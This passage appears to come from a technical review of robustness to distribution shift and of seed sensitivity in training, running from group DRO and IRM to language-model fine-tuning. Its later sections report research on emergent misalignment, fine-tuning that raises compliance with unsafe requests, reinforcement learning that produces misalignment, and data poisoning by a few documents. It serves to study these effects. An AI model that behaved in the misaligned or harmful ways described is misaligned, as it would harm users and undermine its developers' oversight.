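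Their remedy is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and the analyst tunes $C$. In the example with 100 photographs, $C=0.85$ adds 0.38 to the loss of the exceptions and 0.09 to the loss of the rest. Group DRO then gives the two groups equal weight and classifies new exceptions correctly. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

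Zhai and colleagues prove that for very wide networks, a penalty makes little difference unless it clearly worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below ε with the penalty, the outputs differ from those of ordinary training without a penalty by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. They also trained a linear model with 784 weights on six images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training, training with equal group weights and group DRO all ended at the same model weights, both without a penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the three methods ended at different weights and no longer fitted the labels exactly.

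For wide networks, the theorem assumes that the weight on each example settles at a positive value. A similar result holds for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss. Their parameters grow without limit, but the direction of the parameter vector approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, however the examples are weighted.

The theorem assumes very wide networks that are trained indefinitely, and real networks may not behave like very wide ones. Group DRO's 17-point advantage on Waterbirds with standard regularisation suggests that these assumptions matter. Zhai and colleagues suggest several ways around the theorem, such as better starting weights, more data, or a loss that requires larger margins on small groups.

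Protecting rare groups reduces algorithmic stability. With equal weights on the four Waterbirds groups, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of 1/224, compared with 1/4,795 in ordinary training. For a convex loss with a fixed penalty, the stability argument for penalised regression then gives a bound about 21 times as large on how far the solution can move when one of these images is replaced. A stronger penalty counteracts this and also helps with memorisation.

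### Predictors that hold in every environment

Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups, but data from a new source may not be a mixture of those groups. Suppose the two-feature learner has data from two hospitals. The shortcut is right 95% of the time in one hospital and 85% in the other, while the core feature is right 80% of the time in both. With the hospitals as groups, group DRO picks the shortcut because its worst error rate is 15%, compared with 20% for the core feature. The learner then fails at a third hospital, where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. The shortcut's accuracy already differed between the first two hospitals, which was a sign that it might be unstable, and invariance methods are designed to use such differences.

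Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. For every subset of the features, the method tests whether the label depends on those features in the same way in all training environments. It returns the features that appear in every subset that passes. The method assumes that the environments may change the features but not the process that produces the label from its causes, and that the analyst has measured those causes. Under these assumptions, the returned set contains only causes of the label, at a confidence level the analyst chooses.

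The environments must differ enough for the test to detect a change. With 200 examples from each hospital, the shortcut's fall from 95% to 85% is about 3.4 standard deviations, so the test would usually detect it. The test would usually miss a fall from 95% to 93%, which is less than one standard deviation. The method can also be too cautious. If the label is equally common in both hospitals, the empty set also passes the test, and the method returns no features.

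Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends the idea to features that a network learns for itself. It looks for an internal representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The practical version minimises

$$\sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dc}R_e(c\,f)\Big|_{c=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the predictor's output slightly would not lower the loss in any environment.

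If the features and the label are coded as 1 or −1 and the loss is squared error, the best weight for the shortcut alone is 0.9 in the first hospital and 0.7 in the second. A compromise weight of 0.8 gives slopes of −0.16 and 0.16 in the penalty. The best weight for the core feature alone is 0.6 in both hospitals, so the penalty at that weight is zero. A strong enough penalty leads the learner to the core feature, but a weak one only reduces its reliance on the shortcut.

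IRM assumes that some representation has the same relation to the label in every environment, including new ones, and that the training environments differ enough to reveal that representation. IRM shares group DRO's weakness in overparameterised networks. If a network reproduces every training label exactly, all the slopes are zero and the penalty has no effect.

Stable learning by sample reweighting does not need environment labels. In 2020, Shen and colleagues proposed weighting the training examples so that the features become uncorrelated. A shortcut that predicts the label only because it accompanies a core feature then no longer appears useful. This works if the core features have the same relation to the label in every environment and the sample contains enough examples that break the usual pairing of features. If five of 100 photographs break the usual pairing of shape and background,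 those five need half the total weight to make shape and background independent. For estimating an average, the weighted sample is then only about as informative as 19 equally weighted photographs.

On DomainBed, the benchmark on which SWAD later did well, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the methods designed for new environments. Zhai and colleagues cite this comparison and a second large one as evidence that such methods mostly fail to improve on ordinary training in real applications.

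The result may partly reflect how researchers choose a method's settings. They usually have no data from the new source, so they pick the settings with the highest held-out accuracy at the training sources. In the two-hospital example, the shortcut averages 90% accuracy at the training sources and the core feature 80%, so tuning would favour a penalty too weak to remove the shortcut. A practitioner would face the same choice, which makes this a problem for the methods as well as the benchmark.

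Two proposals from 2025 try to overcome these difficulties. One, by Bai and colleagues, uses pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Requiring a linear model to give equal outputs on such a pair forces its weight on the background to zero. Further pairs can rule out other shortcuts, and the method also allows for noisy pairs. It needs no contrast between environments, but someone has to know what can change in an input without affecting its label.

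Yu and colleagues address the loss of data in sample reweighting by averaging several sets of sample weights. If one set gives two similar examples weights of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2, the average uses both equally. Like bagging, averaging reduces the variation between solutions, but it cannot add exceptions to the sample. In the sample of 100 photographs, the figure of 19 already assumes equal weights within each group, so averaging does not raise it.

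### What tabular benchmarks measure

Whether these methods can help depends on what changes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, from concept shift, a change in how the label depends on the inputs. Label shift is a change in how common each label is. If a new region has more nurses and fewer lawyers, a model that predicts income from occupation faces covariate shift. If nurses earn more there than in the training region, the model faces concept shift, and reweighting the training data cannot reveal the new salaries.

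The kind of shift also depends on which features a model uses. When the group proportions in Waterbirds change, the relation between the whole image and the label stays the same, because the bird is still visible, but the relation between the background alone and the label changes. Group DRO and invariance methods try to move the learner from features whose relation to the label changes to stable ones, so they need stable features to exist.

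TableShift contains 15 prediction tasks, each with test data from a source that differs from the training data, such as new schools, regions or types of hospital admission. Gardner and colleagues tested 19 methods, including group DRO and IRM. None consistently beat boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The benchmark includes only tasks on which tuned boosted trees showed a clear difference in accuracy between the training source and the new one. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting students' answers at new schools.

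Some robust methods reduced the drop by lowering accuracy at the training source, not by raising it at the new one. For example, a method that falls from 80% to 76% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate at both sources. Drops tended to be larger where label frequencies changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). Measures of covariate shift and concept shift showed no clear relation to the drop. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the drop and often lowered accuracy at both sources.

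Newer evidence covers cases where only the group proportions change. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), an October preprint, compares many methods on five data sets about income, bank marketing, credit default, online shopping and taxi rides. The methods include tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many other tables. Such a model takes the labelled training table as context and predicts the labels of new rows without further training.

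Each of the four groups combines a label with one value of a binary attribute, such as sex or marital status. Mean group accuracy weights the groups equally, unlike ordinary accuracy. The table shows averages over the five data sets.

| Method | Uses true group labels | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | no | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | no | 72.9% | 46.0% |
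| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | no | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| DRO with CVaR | no | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| DRO with a chi-squared ball | no | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| DRO with a Kullback–Leibler ball | no | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Sample weights that decorrelate the features | no | 68.2% | 44.6% |
| GEORGE (group DRO on estimated groups) | no | 72.7% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM (TabPFN-3 adapted by group DRO on estimated groups) | no | 79.3% | 72.6% |
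| Group DRO | yes | 76.5% | 71.8% |
| TabICL (foundation model), with a context balanced across groups | yes | 80.1% | 72.0% |

Foundation models predicted better in general but barely improved on boosted trees for the worst group. The forms of DRO without groups did no better. Group DRO with true groups raised worst-group accuracy by about 27 points over ordinary neural network training. Balancing a foundation model's context worked about as well, without changing the model's weights.

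The preprint's own method, DR-TFM, comes close to these results without true group labels. It clusters the training rows within each class by the foundation model's internal representations and treats the clusters as groups. It then uses group DRO to train only the small part of TabPFN-3 that determines how much each context row influences a prediction, which has 8,320 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The choice of objective mattered more than training so few weights. When Kim and colleagues trained the whole model instead, worst-group accuracy was 69.0% with group DRO and 48.0% with ordinary training.

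The inventors of DR-TFM ran this comparison, so it may favor their method. They also copied the results for the three forms of DRO without groups and for the decorrelating weights from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. Estimated groups can be fragile too. With eight clusters per class instead of two, DR-TFM's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.6% to 61.4%. GEORGE's results varied considerably with the seed, and on the shopping data its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.5 points over three seeds.

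Kim and colleagues also trained on income data from one American state and tested on another, where both the group proportions and the relation between the inputs and income may differ. Across three such transfers, DR-TFM raised TabPFN-3's average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 68.3%, a much smaller gain than on the five data sets. On the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4%. DR-TFM did better on this transfer when given the true groups, so Kim and colleagues suspect that the estimated groups did not match the ones used for testing.

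## Language models trained with different seeds and data

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the model to predict a huge collection of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The BERT reruns showed that equally accurate copies of a small language model can behave differently on unusual sentences. Researchers have since repeated all three kinds of training with newer models, mostly changing the seed and occasionally the data.

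### Differences between seeds in pretraining

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differ only in their seed, using 4,662 tokens of held-out English text. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). The models came from PolyPythias, a public collection by van der Wal and colleagues with ten independently trained models at each size.

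Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give the next token $w$ the probabilities $p(w)$ and $q(w)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "She poured a cup of". Model A gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.3, and model B gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Both spread the remaining 0.1 over other words in the same way. The divergence is 0.6 × log 2 + 0.3 × log ½ = 0.21. It would be 0 if the models gave every word the same probability, and 2.13 if B gave "tea" 0.01 and "coffee" 0.89.

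Averaged over the text, the divergence between seeds went through four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | What the models learn | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to about 16 | almost nothing; all tokens have similar probabilities | hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | how common each token is | rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | to use the preceding text | falls quickly |
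| Slow reconvergence | after 2,000 | to make better use of long passages | rises slowly in larger models |

The third phase is surprising because the models move apart while each gets better at predicting text. Suppose that in the example "tea" and "coffee" each follow half the time. Before the models use context, both might give each word a probability of 0.001. Their predictions are then identical, with an average loss of −log 0.001 = 6.9. By the time they reach the probabilities above, the loss has fallen to 0.86 and the divergence has risen from 0 to 0.21. Both models have learned that a hot drink comes next, but they give "tea" and "coffee" different probabilities.

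The larger models converged again faster in the last phase. The smallest models hardly converged again, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. Untrained models are fairly close by this measure because they all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable probabilities. They found a broadly similar pattern when the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and the last two phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT.

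Agreement also depends on the word. Models with different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but they disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before. They would therefore probably disagree more on text from a new source with many unusual words than on ordinary text. The trend with size is encouraging for large models, but 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

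### Benchmark scores at 1.3 billion parameters

Small differences in probabilities can change a benchmark score enough to mislead researchers comparing designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that different starting weights or data orders can change accuracy by 2 to 4% among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Academic papers often present improvements of about 2% at this scale.

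Some of that spread may come from the choice of test questions, as Jordan found for image classifiers. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that these models have not yet acquired the skills the benchmarks test. In one of his tests, the text gives three people's birth years and then states, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The models can only guess when asked for the second group's birth years.

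He proposes comparing designs on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, where even small models show clear differences. Several of these differences also appeared in preliminary runs of ordinary pretraining, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

### Averaging models that differ only in their seed

If different seeds lead to different predictions, averaging the models should help, as bagging helps unstable learners. Language-model ensembles usually average the logarithms of the probabilities and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. For $K$ models with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the loss on the correct token $w$ is then

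$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(-\log p_k(w)\big)+\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_v\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k(v)^{1/K}.$$

The first term is the average loss of the individual models. $Z$ is 1 if they all agree and less than 1 otherwise, so $\log Z$ is never positive. The gain from averaging therefore depends only on how much the models disagree. For models A and B, $Z$ is 0.949, and the ensemble's loss is 0.80, compared with 0.86 for either model alone.

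*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain when data are scarce and computation is plentiful. The researchers pretrained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, over many passes. With the usual settings, larger models eventually overfitted. With a much stronger penalty on the weights, up to about 30 times the usual one, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. A curve fitted to four model sizes levelled off at 3.43, the estimated loss for an infinitely large model.

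Averaging many models of 300 million parameters gave an estimated limit of 3.34, compared with 3.43 for one huge model. Tuning the small models for averaging lowered their limit to 3.27. These limits are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of three models already beat 3.43. The estimated limits varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the 0.09 gap between 3.34 and 3.43.

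All members of the ensemble trained on the same text, whereas bagging gives each member a different resample of the training data. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone produced most of the benefit of ensembling. Large ensembles worked best when their members trained for more passes and with a weaker regularization penalty than the best single model. These members overfitted more, which may have helped them learn different features of the text.

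An ensemble of eight models needs eight times the computation of a single member for each prediction. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million parameters to imitate such an ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss, and its loss was still below the estimated limit of 3.43. They also estimate that the usual recipe would need about five times as much data to match their best combination of large models and ensembles. They measured these gains on held-out text and standard benchmarks, so the results do not show that the members' shared mistakes disappear.

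### Fine-tuning again with another seed

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and changing the seed can alter behaviour that matters to users. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two datasets of ordinary questions and answers, leaving out safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, then gave every model 440 unsafe requests. A model's harmfulness score is the share of these it fulfilled.

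In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about one billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes over the data, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of this difference comes from randomness in the answers, because the models in this test sampled their words instead of always choosing the most likely one.

If the models succeeded or failed on each request independently, the range across five runs would typically be at most about 0.05. The range of 0.09 is larger, but it is the widest of 20 (two models, two data sets and five training lengths). Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every combination, so the main finding did not depend on the seed. Harmfulness rose much less when the model trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the content of the new answers matters more than fine-tuning itself.

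A much larger model also varied with the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to write out their reasoning in Greek. They first tried to raise accuracy with five more training datasets, then tested the effect of the seed alone by repeating one recipe with three seeds on a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters. The seed set the data order and some of the starting values for the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds.

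| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Typical share of reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

The range of 7.7 points exceeded the effect of every change to the data or the recipe that the researchers had measured. The largest of those effects was 6.3 points. To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two recipes with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

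$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 4.4 points, this is about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. Three runs give only a rough idea of σ, however. A standard 95% interval would stretch from 2.3 to about 28 points, and two similar scores with one much lower score hardly look like a normal distribution.

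The language of the reasoning did not vary. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, and the released fine-tuned ones reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe reasoning length and the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones as insensitive to the seed. But the rate of failure to end with the requested line ranged from 3% to 41%, so accuracy was not the only unstable trait.

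Reasoning in Greek may have been stable because the training examples demonstrated it consistently, whereas the logic score could depend on small preferences between possible answers. In one case, a new seed made a model far more likely to answer "unknown" to true statements, which cut its success on them from 84.7% to 17.3%.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad answers. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later researchers produced it by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appears only after a distribution shift, because the training examples cover one topic and the harmful answers concern others.

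Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round did restore the misalignment.

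Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed. But they reproduced the original effect, and their control for length applies to recovery and relapse in a single model. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against claims that a model recovers quickly and stays immune than against emergent misalignment itself.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, find a regular pattern. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the network's internal activity for each training prompt and averaged these records into a centre $c$. They then measured how far a test prompt with activity $a$ lies from that centre by

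$$1-\frac{a\cdot c}{\|a\|\,\|c\|},$$

which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

This correlation probably overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. In three of the four training sets, prompts near the centre were also more open-ended, which might itself lead to harmful answers. Open-endedness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

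The same experiments confirm that minor properties of the data matter. Changing the format while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into a code-completion task, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Earlier researchers had found that misaligned models share a common direction of internal change, and that removing it reduces the misalignment. The directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

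These findings are consistent with each other if the model generalises from the form of the examples as well as their subject. An analyst who measures how closely the training prompts resemble the test prompts can then predict part of the variation in the effect, which would seem unpredictable to someone who didn't know that format matters. But sensitivity to format is a practical weakness, because two developers could collect the same bad advice in different formats and get different amounts of misalignment.

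Changing the training schedule seems to matter less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under many step-size schedules, and none gave a clearly better-behaved model with the same or lower training loss. Apparent exceptions shrank as they tested more answers. A solution that fits the bad advice and behaves well elsewhere may exist, but they did not find one by varying the schedule.

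Harmless training data can have side effects too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-seeking, and measured the effect on 23 other traits. Fine-tuning on 50 cooperative answers made all three models more likely to help with harmful requests.

The side effects of fine-tuning in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those in the other two. This suggests that the effects come largely from the training examples, or from something the models have in common, rather than from chance in a single run. They were still hard to predict, as forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model that saw the test questions but no results, correlated only about 0.35 with the measured effects.

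Part of the change did not depend on the trait. Fine-tuning one of the models on almost anything moved it back towards its state before its developer trained it as an assistant. To measure such drift, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on three data sets meant to teach no particular trait. Each trait experiment used only one seed, so the agreement between models is indirect evidence that a second run would give the same result.

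### When bad behaviour begins in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, since the model generates the answers it learns from. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models with 120 billion parameters for giving dangerous advice. Among runs that differed only in their seed, misalignment began several hundred steps later in some than in others, and some showed none within 2,000 steps. In a second experiment, the models were also rewarded for following formatting instructions, and their ability to do so improved steadily in every run.

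One possible reason is that a run may never produce a rare type of answer. Each step used 64 answers, or 128,000 over the whole run. If a type of answer has an initial probability of 1 in 100,000, it first appears after about 1,560 steps on average. In about 28% of runs it never appears, so the reward has nothing to reinforce. Real training is less abrupt because mildly dangerous answers also earned some reward. Models can follow simple instructions from the beginning, so learning that skill doesn't depend on a rare answer appearing by chance.

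Averaging over seeds can hide this behaviour. If half the runs are fully misaligned at some step and the rest are not yet misaligned, average misalignment is 50%, even though no single run is at 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise looking at each run separately.

The experiments mainly tested a protective method. Before the harmful training, the model reads documents that link unsafe behaviour to a special marker. The marker is then present during the harmful training, in the hope that the bad behaviour won't appear without it. This partly worked, but the seed affected how models interpreted the marker. With instructions stating that the model was *not* in the marked mode, one of three runs gave harmful answers to both risky-advice and general questions, one did so mainly for risky advice, and one became safer on both.

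The researchers also repeated the preparation with a new set of documents of the same size, produced in the same way, which comes close to redrawing the training sample. The results were similar after ordinary fine-tuning on dangerous advice.

| Collection of documents | Harmful answers to risky-advice questions | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 17% |
| Fresh | 26% | 19% |

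After reinforcement learning, however, the fresh collection protected the model far less than the original one. The researchers conclude that chance partly determines whether the protection survives reinforcement learning. With only one fresh collection, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the documents and how much from other randomness in training.

### What researchers have repeated

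A new seed changes the order of the training examples but not which examples the model sees. Most of these experiments therefore do not measure whether a model stays stable when the training sample is redrawn.

| Study | Stage | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Pretraining | Seed |
| Kim and colleagues | Pretraining | Seed, including data order or starting weights alone |
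| Allen-Zhu | Pretraining | Starting weights, data order or both |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Seed; also the data set |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning | Seed; also the data and the recipe |
| Rao and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Length of the answers and order of safe and risky data |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Topic and format of the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Data set and step-size schedule |
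| Hunter and colleagues | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Target trait, plus three neutral data sets |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Seed, plus one fresh collection of preparatory documents |

Researchers also reported in 2025 that a small number of deliberately chosen documents can alter a model's behaviour, and that this number is nearly constant across model sizes. A model that is stable under random changes to its training data may therefore still be sensitive to deliberate ones.

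Pretraining a large model repeatedly is expensive. Google has released repeated runs of BERT, and PolyPythias provides ten runs at each model size, up to 410 million parameters. No large developer appears to have published repeated pretraining runs of a flagship model. Outsiders can fine-tune an open model many times, as several of these teams did, but every copy starts from the same pretrained weights, so they can't see what differences a second pretraining run would have produced.
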